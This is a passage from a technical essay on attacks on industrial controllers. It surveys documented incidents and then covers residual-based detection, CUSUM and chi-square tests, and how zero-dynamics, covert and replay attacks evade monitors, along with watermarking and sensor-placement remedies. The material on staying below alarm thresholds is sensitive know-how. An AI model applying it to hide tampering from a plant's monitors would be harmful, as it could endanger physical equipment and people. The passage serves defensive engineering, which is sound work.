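The warning describes attackers using AI against conventional controllers. The agencies say that AI greatly reduces the expertise and time needed to write a working attack script, which weakens any defence that relies on PLCs being obscure. In Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026), Benny Czarny, who runs the security company OPSWAT, says this makes the problem more urgent, but the remedy is still to remove the attackers' path to the controller. The French refrigeration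 attacks two months later support his view, since anyone who could guess a weak password could access the controllers.

In June, US agencies warned that intruders had altered automatic tank gauges, which measure the fuel in storage tanks and can warn of leaks. The government had not attributed the activity to anyone, according to *CISA, Partners Release Fact Sheet on Securing Automatic Tank Gauge Systems*. Someone who can falsify a gauge can hide an overfilled or leaking tank, even though the gauge doesn't move anything.

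In 2023 a group called CyberAv3ngers, which the US government links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, defaced the screen of a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and staff switched to manual operation. Industrial Cyber Brief's *CyberAv3ngers now target safety controls on exposed controllers* (2026) summarises a finding by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, that by December 2026 the group had moved on to manipulating safety controls at water and energy sites in the US and UK. If the finding is right, the attackers have gone from defacing a screen, which staff see at once, to making changes that are much less visible. This is a reason to test safety functions regularly, and the brief advises owners to review control logic and alarms for unexpected changes.

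### Patterns across the cases

The table compares nine cases, counting the Polish farms and the smaller Polish heat plant as separate cases and the European refrigeration attacks as one. It omits the large Polish plant because the attack there never reached the physical process.

| Case | What the attackers altered | Did they hide the effect? | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy, 2000 | Pump commands and alarms | Partly, by suppressing alarms | Repairs at the pumps, then an arrest |
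| Natanz, to 2010 | Control logic and the readings operators saw | Yes | Probably the attackers' own restraint |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Breaker commands | No | Manual operation |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Breaker commands | No | Manual operation |
| Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Safety logic | No effect yet to hide | The safety controllers' own check |
| Køge, 2024 | Water pressure, probably through a pump setting | No sign of it | Unclear |
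| Polish farms, 2025 | Software for remote control; some protection relays | No | The farms ran without remote control |
| Polish heat plant, 2025 | Operating state of the PLCs | No, but it passed for an error | Staff restored the controllers from backups |
| European refrigeration, 2026 | Settings and defrost commands | No sign of it | Quick correction at the blood service; little in French shops |

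In six of the nine attacks, the attackers used commands or settings that the equipment accepts in normal service. They stopped pumps, opened breakers, changed a pressure, halted controllers and started defrost cycles. Køge is the least certain of the six. Two of the remaining attacks targeted control or safety logic, and the third, on the Polish farms, destroyed software. None of the nine is known to have used a signal calculated to stay below a monitor's alarm threshold. Even Stuxnet seems to have relied on a crude schedule of stresses and a recording to hide it.

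An attacker who can already open a breaker has little need for a carefully designed signal. A zero-dynamics attack requires a perfect plant model, but the French supermarkets were vulnerable to people who may have known nothing about a particular shop's refrigeration. For an owner with limited money, closing off that kind of access is a higher priority than buying a better monitor.

Concealment was just as uncommon. Natanz is the only case in which the attackers clearly gave operators false information about the process, though Boden partly concealed his attack by suppressing alarms. Both attacks continued for months. In most of the others, the attackers wanted a quick, visible result, such as a city blackout or a warm freezer.

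At Maroochy, in Saudi Arabia and at the Polish heat plant, staff could see that something was wrong but blamed faulty equipment or a colleague's mistake. A learned controller could make the cause easier to misread, judging by the operators' telephone calls at Yokkaichi.

Independent protection contained one of the nine attacks, the Saudi one, and only because the attackers made a mistake. People at the site did more, closing the breakers in both Ukrainian attacks and reloading the controllers in Poland. Attackers seem to understand this, because in both Ukrainian and both Polish attacks they also damaged equipment or software that staff would have used to recover remotely. A fallback for a learned policy is therefore less useful if staff have to activate it over the same network. The low count for automatic protection is partly an artefact of reporting, however, because when a pressure relief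 valve or a motor's overload cut-out works, the event may never be published.

These cases also show that a checker between a policy and its actuators would need information about who sent each command and whether the controller had actually issued it. Opening a breaker or stopping a pump is usually legitimate, so the command alone is not enough to tell whether it is legitimate on a given occasion.

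### What the record leaves out

The nine cases were chosen because they are well documented, so the proportions above cannot be read as rates. Crude attacks with visible effects are much more likely to be recorded than slow ones. If an attacker shortened a compressor's life by starting it too often, most owners would assume ordinary wear and call a repair company without reporting a crime.

Evidence also disappears. Staff at the Polish heat plant erased the controllers' logs by resetting the controllers, which was reasonable with a turbine down in winter. The attackers damaged the device they had entered through, and investigators recovered nothing from it. Official confirmation can also take a long time. Denmark's intelligence service did not blame Russia for the 2024 attack on the water utility until December 2025, in an assessment that described cases previously unknown to the public.

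Some famous incidents may not have been attacks. In February 2021, the sheriff responsible for Oldsmar, Florida, announced that an intruder had raised the setpoint for sodium hydroxide at the town's water plant from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator saw the change and reversed it at once. This was a standard example of setpoint tampering until 2023, when the former city manager said an employee had probably done it by accident, and the FBI said it could not confirm a targeted intrusion. In 2011, a water pump failure in Illinois was suspected to be an attack after someone found a login from Russia in the records, but the login belonged to a contractor who was on holiday there.

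Surveys can reach incidents that never become public. For its 2025 survey, the SANS Institute, a security training company, asked more than 330 people who work in industrial security about the previous year. About a fifth said their organisation had had an incident, and around four in ten of those incidents disrupted operations. However, the respondents chose to take part, and they may work for organisations that are better at noticing incidents or have had more of them. "Disrupted operations" also covers a factory that stopped because ransomware had locked its office computers. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often anyone alters a command to an actuator.

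Attribution is disputed even in well-studied cases. The Wikipedia article *2025 cyberattack on Polish power grid* reports that CERT Polska attributed the Polish attacks to a group known as Berserk Bear, while the security companies ESET and Dragos pointed to another group, Sandworm (ESET with medium confidence). Western governments tie the two groups to different Russian intelligence services. Denmark blamed a pro-Russian group called Z-Pentest for the Køge attack and said the group had links to the Russian state. The United States and Israel are widely reported to be behind Stuxnet but have never formally acknowledged it. No authority has publicly named a culprit for the refrigeration attacks.

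An attacker's identity matters to an owner mainly as a clue to patience and resources. A state that has spent months inside a network could plausibly build the detailed plant model that the more demanding attacks require, while a group looking for publicity probably wouldn't bother. But the physical effects in the table don't closely match the type of attacker. Suspected state groups opened breakers and stopped PLCs, which are among the simplest ways to disrupt a plant, and a single former contractor disrupted a sewage system for weeks.

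None of these cases is known to have involved a learned controller, and there is no known public report of an actuator attack on one. This is weak evidence that such controllers are safe, because industry uses few of them and most are recent. Investigators who found a stopped PLC or a reprogrammed drive might also have had no reason to mention the software that chose the setpoints. The attackers reached equipment of the same kind that carries out a learned policy's commands, including PLCs, drives and refrigeration controllers.

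## Detecting tampering by comparing commands with physical response

A monitor can detect tampering by checking whether the equipment is doing what the controller told it to do, which security researchers call physics-based detection. If the controller has ordered a pump to stop and the tank keeps filling, something is wrong with the pump, the level sensor or their connection to the controller. A check on whether a command is allowed would have missed most of the recorded attacks.

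### From command to residual

The monitor stores a copy of each command as the controller issues it, before the command enters the actuation channel. It then uses a model of the plant to predict the next sensor readings. Control engineers call the program that does this an observer. It keeps a running estimate, x̂, of the plant's state. With A, B and C as in the loop equations, and in the form that Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, use:

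rₖ = yₖ − C x̂ₖ

x̂ₖ₊₁ = A x̂ₖ + B uₖ + L rₖ

The residual, r, is the actual reading minus the predicted one. The observer uses the issued command, u, to move its estimate forward in time, and corrects the estimate by the residual multiplied by a gain, L. A Kalman filter is an observer whose gain minimises the average squared error of the estimate, given how noisy the plant and sensors are.

During an actuator attack, the plant receives the altered command while the observer still uses the issued one. If e is the error in the estimate (x − x̂), subtracting the observer's equation from the plant's gives

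eₖ₊₁ = (A − LC) eₖ + BΓaₖ + noise

The injected term, a, pushes the estimate away from the true state, and the error appears in the residual. The controller's commands cancel out because the plant and the observer both receive them.

In the earlier made-up example, an attacker adds 2 degrees to every command, and feedback cuts the final temperature error to 0.4 degrees. With a perfect sensor and a gain of 0.5, the residual rises to 0.2, then 0.28, then 0.31 degrees, and settles at 0.33, whether or not the controller responds. Feedback therefore makes the tampering harder to notice on a thermometer but doesn't hide it from a monitor that has the commands.

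A gain of 0.1 would let the residual grow to 1 degree, because the observer would adjust less to the false behaviour. But a lower gain isn't always better, because ordinary disturbances would also leave larger residuals. Dong and Teixeira prove that the Kalman gain is the best choice at the moment a constant false offset on a sensor begins. It may not be best later, so they also design gains for the next step and for the long run.

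### What the monitor has to trust

The command copy is useful only if it records what the controller issued. A monitor that reads commands downstream of the tampering will predict the effect of the false command, and the plant's response will match the prediction.

Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, found this problem in a surgical research robot. One of their tests compares the arm's motion with the motor torque in the robot's log. If the log records the torque after an attacker has altered it, this test cannot detect the change, because the arm's motion matches the altered torque. A second test, which compares the arm's position with the position the control software commanded, does detect altered torque.

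One remedy, proposed in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026), is to run the same observer at both ends of the network. The observer at the plant uses the commands that arrived and the readings the sensors sent, so it can find ordinary faults. The observer at the control station uses the commands as issued and the readings as received, so it can find tampering on the network. This helps with a problem seen at Maroochy and the Polish heat plant, where staff mistook attacks for faults or errors.

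The monitor also needs at least some genuine readings. In a test by Urbina and colleagues at a water-treatment testbed, the attacker kept an acid pump running after the PLC had commanded it to stop, and sent back false messages that the pump was off. The pH sensor still gave true readings, and a monitor using them raised an alarm. If an attacker can falsify all the relevant readings consistently, or if the plant can move in ways that no sensor shows, no test of the residual will detect the attack.

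The model can fail without any attacker, because equipment ages and operating conditions change. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) set a threshold on the residuals of each of five published detectors so that only 1% of normal training data exceeded it. On later recordings from SWaT, the same water-treatment testbed, four of the detectors flagged about 80% of normal readings, and the fifth flagged 1.3%.

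A monitor that continually updates its model of normal operation can come to treat a long attack as normal. One of the SWaT attacks lasted ten hours, and continual updating made one detector worse at separating attacks from normal operation. Across 15 combinations of detector and testbed, Shi and colleagues measured how often a reading taken during an attack scored higher than a normal one. The average was 75% with no updates, 76% with updates everywhere, and 81% with updates only where the residuals had been high for most of the recording. The last policy used the whole recording to decide where to update, so a live monitor could not apply it in the same form. Until a live version exists, updating only with data from periods that staff have checked would be safer.

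### Three tests for a residual

The simplest test raises an alarm when one residual is too large in either direction:

|rₖ| > τ

The threshold, τ, can be different for each sensor. A plant with many sensors can combine their residuals in a chi-square test:

gₖ = rₖᵀ Σ⁻¹ rₖ > τ

The vector r contains the residuals at step k, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how much they normally vary, separately and together. Dividing by Σ gives more weight to unusual combinations. If two thermometers on the same pipe normally read high or low together, a half-degree gap between them raises g more than a half-degree error they share. With a single sensor, g is the squared residual divided by its variance, so the test is equivalent to a threshold on the residual's size.

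*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) describes the chi-square test as the most widely deployed check for bad data in power-grid monitoring. Some monitors average g over a window of recent samples before comparing it with the threshold, as in *Mitigating Timing-Based Attacks in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026).

The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test keeps a running total:

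Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − δ)

The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds τ, then resets S to zero. Its designer sets δ a little above the average size of a normal residual, so S stays near zero in normal operation but climbs if residuals remain slightly larger than usual. A simple threshold and a single-sample chi-square test ignore past residuals, and Urbina and colleagues found that the great majority of earlier detectors did the same.

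### How small shifts add up

Suppose a monitor computes one residual each second. In normal operation, the residuals are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation (sigma) of one. A three-sigma threshold then gives a false alarm about once in 370 samples, or more than 230 times a day, and operators would soon ignore the alarms. A five-sigma threshold gives a false alarm about once every 20 days.

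If tampering shifts every residual by one sigma, a residual crosses the three-sigma threshold only about once in 44 samples, which is hard to pick out among the false alarms. It crosses the five-sigma threshold about once in nine hours. Averaging 25 samples, however, reduces the noise to a fifth of a sigma but leaves the shift at one sigma, so the shift is five standard errors from zero.

CUSUM also accumulates evidence, but without a fixed window. The version in the table adds each residual to a running total and subtracts 0.5 each time. It keeps a second total for shifts in the opposite direction and raises an alarm when either total reaches 12. Its figures come from a standard approximation.

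| Test | Average time between false alarms | Average time to catch a steady one-sigma shift |
|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma threshold | 6 minutes | 44 seconds |
| Five-sigma threshold | 20 days | 9 hours |
| CUSUM | 6 days | 24 seconds |

This CUSUM detects large changes more slowly than a simple threshold does. A sudden six-sigma jump would usually cross the five-sigma threshold on the first sample, but the CUSUM would usually need three. A plant that can be damaged within a second or two therefore needs a simple threshold as well. Slow sampling also delays detection. The cooling policy receives readings every five minutes, so 25 samples would take about two hours. A monitor for that plant should use the faster readings available to the local controllers.

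Real residuals rarely fit these assumptions so neatly. On recordings from another industrial testbed, Shi and colleagues set a threshold that should have flagged 0.5% of normal readings, but it flagged 2.2%. Slow disturbances also make successive residuals similar, so averaging 25 of them removes less noise than the calculation assumes. An owner should measure the false-alarm rate over weeks of normal operation before relying on the detector.

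### How much damage a detector still permits

Researchers often report the share of attacks that a detector catches at a given false-alarm rate. Urbina and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure when the attacker knows the detector. Such an attacker stays below whatever threshold the owner chooses, so the share caught is zero for every detector.

They instead measure how far an undetected attacker can push a physical quantity in a given time, and compare detectors at the same average time between false alarms. An owner can compare the result, such as a fall in pH per minute, with the level at which equipment fails. Time between false alarms is also easier to interpret than a percentage, because a false alarm rate of 0.1% could mean one a day or several an hour, depending on how often the monitor makes a decision.

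The team applied this measure at SWaT, a room-sized plant in Singapore that purifies water in six stages. In the stage that controls acidity, a simple linear model with a CUSUM test detected every crude attack, including the one on the acid pump, which a simple threshold missed. The team then assumed an attacker who knew the model, the test and the threshold. When the detector used a more detailed linear model, this attacker could bring the water below pH 5, which damages the filter membranes, in less than three minutes. The best nonlinear model extended that to more than five minutes, but no model prevented the attack indefinitely. The extra time helps only if something else, such as an independent cut-out on the acid supply, acts before it runs out.

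In another stage, the attacker falsified a level sensor to make a tank overflow. A simple threshold prevented a spill only when set so tight that it raised many false alarms. A CUSUM test prevented it with one false alarm about every 170 minutes. The paper describes that rate as tolerable, but it amounts to eight or nine false alarms a day for one tank. The estimate also comes from eight hours of normal operation, which would have contained only about three false alarms.

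They also recorded traffic at a working American water utility with more than 100 PLCs and, without attacking it, calculated how far false readings could have drifted undetected. CUSUM again limited this drift more than a simple threshold did. A model of two closely related signals also limited it more than a model of one, provided the attacker could falsify only one of the two.

Actuator attacks had to be simulated, because avoiding detection on the testbed would have meant switching its pumps on and off fast enough to damage them. The simulated controller had to keep a power grid's frequency at 60 Hz, and the monitor had access to the issued commands but not the altered ones. When the monitor's model used both commands and readings, an undetected attack could shift the frequency only about a tenth as far as when the model used past readings alone.

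When the controller responded only to the present error, the attacker could hold the frequency away from 60 Hz for as long as the attack lasted. When it also acted on accumulated error, its correction kept growing, and the attacker had to reduce the tampering to zero to stay hidden. The temporary deviation could still be large, and a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 Hz can permanently damage generators. A learned policy may have no equivalent of this accumulated-error term, so owners cannot assume they have the same protection.

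Hiding an actuator attack was harder than hiding false readings because an attacker who alters commands has to predict how the plant will respond, rather than choosing exactly what the monitor receives. The simulated attacker knew future electricity demand perfectly, so a real one would probably achieve less.

The method may understate the damage, because it counts only attacks that cause no alarms. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) also considers hidden attacks, which set off alarms at the same rate as ordinary noise. If staff are used to several false alarms a day, an attacker can do more damage unnoticed than a test that forbids any alarm would suggest. Information theory can bound the damage for every possible test, but an owner choosing between two available monitors still needs a comparison like Urbina's.

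### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Many recent detectors protect only sensor data. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2025) explicitly assumes that the actuators have not been tampered with. In its simulations of a pendulum balanced on a moving cart, the monitor compares the latest residual with the average of the last 20. Over three trials, it flagged 82–86% of the samples taken during an attack and 1–2% of normal samples. A CUSUM-based detector flagged 30–48% of the attack samples, with slightly more false positives.

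The comparison somewhat favours the new detector, because the rival is designed to raise a first alarm quickly rather than to flag every affected sample. At one sample a second, a 1% false-positive rate would also mean a false alarm about every 100 seconds. The simulated attacker added random, fluctuating errors to the readings. A constant shift in the residual would cancel out of this test after 20 samples, because it would raise the average and the latest value equally. The results are therefore poor evidence about slow, steady tampering. Das and colleagues also leave out attackers who deliberately stay below the threshold.

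In *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, Andersson and Dán (2026) present a method that responds to attacks as well as detecting them. They simulate a cart that balances a pole using a wheel encoder, a camera and a motion sensor. A Kalman filter and a CUSUM test produce separate alerts for position, speed, angle and rotation. The software identifies the sensor that best explains the pattern of alerts, stops using it, and recalculates recent estimates without it. It can also make small test movements when the evidence is unclear. In 50 simulated runs of each attack, the pole fell much less often than with the competing methods, all of which failed every time in the longer attacks.

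This design also assumes that the attacker cannot alter the control input. The software treats only sensors as possible causes, so if someone tampered with a command, it would probably identify a healthy sensor as the cause and might stop using it. An automatic response of this kind needs a way to recognise actuator tampering before anyone connects it to a plant where such tampering is a realistic threat.

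The surgical-robot study covers both commands and readings. Zhang and colleagues added simulated tampering at three points to recordings of normal operation and looked for the smallest deviation at the instrument tip that their tests could detect. They compared the results with a clinical tolerance of 1 mm.

| What the attacker alters | Smallest distinguishable deviation |
|---|---|
| Motor torque, after the safety checks | 0.53 mm |
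| Reported joint position | 0.81 mm |
| Desired position, before the servo controller | 2.85 mm |

The largest figure is for tampering with the desired position, because the servo controller follows the false target accurately and leaves only a brief mismatch. A faster, more precise servo would make this tampering harder to detect. False setpoints in the cooling plant pose the same problem for a monitor that receives only the altered setpoint.

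These figures describe how well the tests separate tampered from normal data, and do not include a working alarm. "Distinguishable" means that a tampered stretch of data scored higher than a normal one 90% of the time. The monitor makes 15,850 decisions an hour, so even a 0.1% false-positive rate would give about 16 false alarms an hour. The study also included a neural-network detector, which distinguished sudden false readings of only 0.14 mm by the same standard. Under a limit on false alarms, that detector had no usable setting for any of the three patterns of false readings tested.

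Slow changes were even harder to detect. Over six hours under load, one joint's reported position drifted by 0.8 degrees as its cable stretched, without any tampering. The change within each quarter-second window was thousands of times too small for the fast tests to detect. An hourly comparison with an external sensor and two other joints could distinguish false drift of 0.65 mm, but an attacker who altered both sets of readings consistently could defeat it.

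## Attacks that leave no trace in the sensor readings, and their remedies

Some tampering produces no residual, so changing the threshold or averaging for longer won't catch it. Pasqualetti and colleagues call an attack undetectable if the plant could have produced the same readings without any attack, from some other starting state. A monitor that relies on those readings cannot tell the two cases apart, however much data it collects. They prove that in a linear plant without noise, an attack is undetectable exactly when it excites only the zero dynamics, the internal motions that inputs can drive while the measured outputs stay unchanged.

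### A motion the sensors do not show

The water levels in Teixeira and colleagues' experiments can change in a way that leaves no trace in the sensor readings. Two pumps feed two upper and two lower tanks, and only the lower tanks have level sensors. A fixed valve splits each pump's flow. Pump 1 sends part of its water to lower tank 1 and the rest to upper tank 4, which drains into lower tank 2. Pump 2 sends part of its water to tank 2 and the rest to upper tank 3, which drains into tank 1.

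A lower tank's level stays constant as long as its total inflow does. Suppose tank 3 begins to drain more slowly into tank 1. Extra water from pump 1 can make up the difference, but some of that water also goes to tank 4, which then drains faster into tank 2. Tank 2's level then stays constant only if pump 2 slows down, which sends even less water to tank 3. Tank 4 fills and tank 3 empties while both sensors show steady levels.

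The valve positions determine whether this motion grows. If each pump sends 70% of its water to a lower tank, a shortfall of one litre a minute from tank 3 shrinks to about 0.2 litres a minute after one trip round the loop, and the motion fades. If each pump sends only 40% to a lower tank, the shortfall grows to 2.25 litres a minute after one trip and keeps growing with each further trip. In control terms, the plant has a stable zero in the first case and an unstable zero in the second.

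The controller receives unchanged sensor readings, so it issues the same commands it would have issued without the attack, and feedback does not correct the motion. This applies to both learned policies and PID controllers.

### Static, dynamic and active monitors

A static monitor, such as the bad-data check in power grids, checks each set of readings separately, using the fixed relations between sensors. It can find a false reading that contradicts the others, but Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that it cannot detect any attack that acts only on the physical state, because every state the plant can reach, however dangerous, gives consistent readings. False commands act on the state, so a purely static check does not protect against actuator tampering.

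A dynamic monitor, such as the observers described earlier, also uses a model of how the plant evolves, so it can compare readings taken at different times. In their companion paper, Pasqualetti and colleagues design an observer that detects every attack except the undetectable ones. If there is no noise and the observer starts from the plant's true state, its residual stays at zero if and only if there is no attack. If the starting state is unknown, the observer starts with an error and may miss an attack that dies away at least as fast as that error. They also mention observers that settle within a fixed time, which remove this limitation once that time has passed.

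An active monitor adds a test signal to the plant and looks for the response. In a linear plant, the readings are the sum of the response to the test signal and the response to the attack, so an attack that contributes nothing to the readings stays hidden whatever the test signal is. Pasqualetti and colleagues conclude that an active monitor misses the same attacks as a dynamic one, and that the attacker doesn't need to know the test signal to evade detection. Noise adds to the readings in the same way as a test signal, so it doesn't expose these attacks either.

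### Checking a plant model for hidden motions

An owner with a model of the plant can look for zeros before anyone attacks. With A, B, C and Γ as in the loop equations, and a semicolon marking a new row, the check uses the matrix

M(ν) = [ νI − A , −BΓ ; C , 0 ]

Γ should cover the command channels an attacker might reach, and C should include only the sensors the owner trusts. For most plants with enough sensors, M has full column rank at almost every value of ν, so no column is a linear combination of the others. The values of ν at which the rank drops are called zeros. Each zero corresponds to a hidden motion that is multiplied by ν at every time step, so the motion fades if |ν| < 1 and grows if |ν| > 1.

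A made-up plant has two states, and only the first has a sensor. The rows of A are (0.5, 0.2) and (0, 0.8), and one unit of command moves the measured state by 1 and the hidden state by b. The determinant of M is ν − 0.8 + 0.2b, so the rank drops at ν = 0.8 − 0.2b. If b is 1, the zero is 0.6, and a hidden motion shrinks to less than 1% of its size in ten steps. If b is −2, the zero is 1.2, and the motion grows about sixfold in ten steps and 38-fold in twenty. Adding a sensor for the second state gives M another row, and its rank then doesn't drop at any ν.

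If an attacker can reach more command channels than there are trusted sensors, M has more columns than rows, and hidden motions always exist. An attacker inside the cooling plant's building management system could reach all 12 commands, so the owner would need at least 12 readings that don't depend on that system. Even that may not be enough, because a plant's layout can still create zeros. The tank rig, for example, has zeros even though it has two sensors for its two pumps.

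The result is also only as reliable as the model. A chiller plant with two operating modes needs a separate check for each mode. If the model leaves out a slow internal change, such as oil building up in the wrong part of a machine, the check will miss any motion that involves it.

### The four-tank experiments

If a zero-dynamics attacker's plant model is slightly wrong, part of the effect reaches the sensors. In theory, the hidden motion must also be under way when the attack begins. A real plant starts without it, and this mismatch disturbs the readings. If the motion grows, it needs ever larger changes in the commands, until an actuator reaches its limit. Real equipment is also nonlinear. For example, the flow out of a tank depends on the square root of its level.

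Teixeira and colleagues tested how much these obstacles help the defender. The computer that controlled their tanks ran a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, which minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared commands, with an added term for accumulated error. It also ran a Kalman filter and raised an alarm when the size of the residual reached 0.40.

| Trial | What the researchers did | Effect on the tanks | Residual |
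|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Dropped 90% of messages from both sensors | No significant change | Rose but stayed below the threshold |
| Replay | Replayed sensor 2 for about 190 seconds and opened the tap on tank 4 for 80 of them | Tank 4 emptied | Stayed below the threshold |
| Bias injection | Slowly added an offset to pump 1 and sensor 1 | Tank 4 overflowed | Stayed below the threshold |
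| Zero-dynamics | Altered both pump commands | Tank 3 emptied | Rose slightly at the start and crossed the threshold only after the tank was empty |

When a message failed to arrive, the controller reused the last reading received, which kept the tanks steady. Missing messages are easy to notice, but according to the paper, staff may blame them on a poor network.

In the replay trial, one of the two sensors still gave true readings. The theft stayed hidden because tank 4 drains only into tank 2, whose readings the researchers were replacing. They needed to know the layout to choose a disturbance that the other sensor wouldn't register. They also continued the playback for about 100 seconds after closing the tap, until the levels had recovered. In the bias trial, they removed the offset after the overflow, and the tanks returned to their setpoint. An operator who checked the levels an hour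 later would have found nothing wrong in either case.

The zero-dynamics trial ran into several of the practical obstacles. The slight early rise in the residual is consistent with a mismatch at the start. The alarm came only when the tank emptied and a pump reached its limit, which made the linear model invalid. The researchers were attacking their own small rig, which they could model well, so the trial is close to the best case for an attacker. Still, it shows that an attacker's imperfect model and a plant's nonlinearity do not provide enough protection.

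The paper reports no trial of a countermeasure, but it warns that oversized actuators let an attacker continue for longer before reaching a limit. An owner could therefore restrict a pump to the range it needs, provided the restriction is in the drive or the pump itself, where the attacker cannot tamper with it. Another remedy on this rig is to set the valves to send more water directly to the lower tanks, which makes the zero stable. The bias trial used such a setting.

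### Covert and replay attacks

An attacker who also controls the sensor data can hide tampering without relying on zero dynamics. In a covert attack, the attacker alters the commands, uses a model to predict how the readings will change, and subtracts that change from what the sensors report. Griffioen, Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2019), in *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that the readings then have exactly the same probability distribution as in normal operation. No statistical test on the readings can detect the attack, with or without noise.

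A replay attack hides the plant's true condition by substituting recorded sensor readings for live ones, as Stuxnet did. According to Zaman and Safarinejadian (2020), in *Security Analysis and Fault Detection Against Stealthy Replay Attacks*, the attacker only has to know how the system behaves in steady state. A plant that runs steadily for hours is therefore an easier target than one whose output changes constantly.

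Replay attacks can sometimes be detected because the observer combines the old readings with the controller's current commands, which produces a mismatch. Liu, Mo and Johansson explain in *Active Detection against Replay Attack* that this mismatch is multiplied at each step by a matrix that depends on the plant, the controller and the observer. Detection becomes certain if the matrix makes the mismatch grow, but if the mismatch shrinks, the alarm rate falls back to the ordinary false-alarm rate.

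In the running example, A = 0.9, B = 0.1, the controller commands −4 times the estimated deviation, and the observer gain is 0.5. The multiplier is then about 0.22, so only about 1% of the mismatch remains after three steps. A well-tuned controller and observer therefore help hide the recording.

*A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS* (Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra, 2022) reports a replay attack on WADI, a scaled-down city water network in Singapore. The attacker used a valve to simulate a leak and replayed old data for the pressure sensors, the flow sensor and the consumers' control valves. The residuals of both pressure sensors stayed within the limits of a CUSUM detector while the attacker took water from the system. This is stronger evidence than the tank rig provides, because the network is much larger and the detector accumulated deviations over time.

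### Adding or moving sensors

On the tank rig, adding a trustworthy level sensor to either upper tank would eliminate the zero dynamics. If the sensor is in tank 3, a steady level there shows that nobody is altering pump 2. If tank 1 is steady too, nobody is altering pump 1, and a steady tank 2 then rules out a change in tank 4. Moving one of the existing sensors to an upper tank would also expose false pump commands, but it would leave a lower tank unmeasured, and the controller has to regulate both lower levels.

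*Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2011) compares two kinds of monitor on a standard test grid with 14 nodes. A static monitor can miss an attack that falsifies as few as four of its measurements. The paper's dynamic monitor detects every attack on the measurements, provided that a single voltage angle or generator rotor angle is measured exactly. This result assumes that there is no noise and that the attacker cannot alter the exact measurement. It covers only falsified readings, so a grid operator would need a separate check for false commands.

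If an extra sensor has its own path to the monitor, a covert attacker has to find a motion that this sensor doesn't register. The owner can look for such motions by repeating the rank check with only the independent sensors in C. A separate power meter on each compressor would be a reasonable candidate for the cooling plant, because a compressor's electricity use responds quickly to its command.

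Identifying which component is under attack takes more sensors than detecting that an attack is happening. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that a monitor can always identify an attack on k components only if every attack on up to 2k components is detectable. For example, to locate tampering with one component, the owner has to be able to detect tampering with any two.

The number of combinations to check also grows quickly. With 30 components and k = 3, there are 593,775 sets of six. Pasqualetti and colleagues offer a shortcut that uses only the pattern of connections between components. Its answer holds for almost all plants with that pattern, so an engineer could use it at the design stage, before measuring the plant's parameters.

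### Watermarks

In 2009 Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a remedy for replay that needs no new sensors. The controller adds a small random signal to each command:

uₖ = u*ₖ + Δuₖ

Here u* is the command the controller would otherwise have issued and Δu is the watermark, which averages zero and is different every time. The watermark slightly disturbs the plant, and genuine readings show the disturbance. A replayed recording shows the response to an old watermark instead. Ahmed and colleagues compare the method to a challenge and response, with the watermark as the challenge and the readings as the response.

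Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that test signals such as watermarks do not help detect the best possible attack by someone who knows the plant perfectly. A watermark can still expose replay, because replay replaces the genuine readings and so deletes the response to the current watermark. A zero-dynamics attack leaves the genuine readings alone, and a covert attack subtracts only the attacker's own effect from them, so in both cases the expected response to the watermark is still present and the monitor detects nothing wrong. Pasqualetti and colleagues conclude that replay is not a worst-case attack.

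In *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks*, Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro re-examined the security of Mo and Sinopoli's scheme. According to Liu and colleagues, this line of work found that the scheme misses a stronger class of attacker, and proposed using several watermarks in response. The basic version is still useful, because an attacker is far more likely to have a recording than a perfect model.

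It has a cost, because the controller is deliberately issuing commands that are slightly wrong. Liu and colleagues give the increase in the LQG cost as

ΔJ = tr[(V + BᵀSB) Q]

where Q is the covariance of the watermark, V is the weight on squared commands, and S measures how much a deviation now will cost in future. The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries. During a replay attack, the expected value of the chi-square statistic rises from m, the number of sensors, to

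m + 2 tr(CᵀΣ⁻¹CU)

where Σ is the residual's normal covariance and U is the watermark's accumulated effect on the state estimate. Both increases are proportional to Q. Doubling the watermark's variance doubles the cost and doubles the rise in the statistic.

In the running example, suppose random disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.08 degrees per step and sensor errors have a standard deviation of 0.09 degrees, which makes the observer gain of 0.5 optimal. The command of −4 times the deviation is optimal if a squared command is weighted 1/44 as much as a squared temperature error. The plant takes one reading a second. The table shows how long it takes for the evidence of a replay to reach five standard errors from normal.

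| Increase in control cost | Standard deviation of the watermark | Detection from the size of the residual | Detection by looking for the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 degrees | 8 hours | 20 minutes |
| 50% | 0.42 degrees | 19 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 100% | 0.60 degrees | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |

The last column assumes that the monitor stores each watermark and calculates how the residual would move if the readings were old. Liu and colleagues describe an optimal test that does this. This test needs no extra disturbance, so an owner should improve the test before strengthening the watermark.

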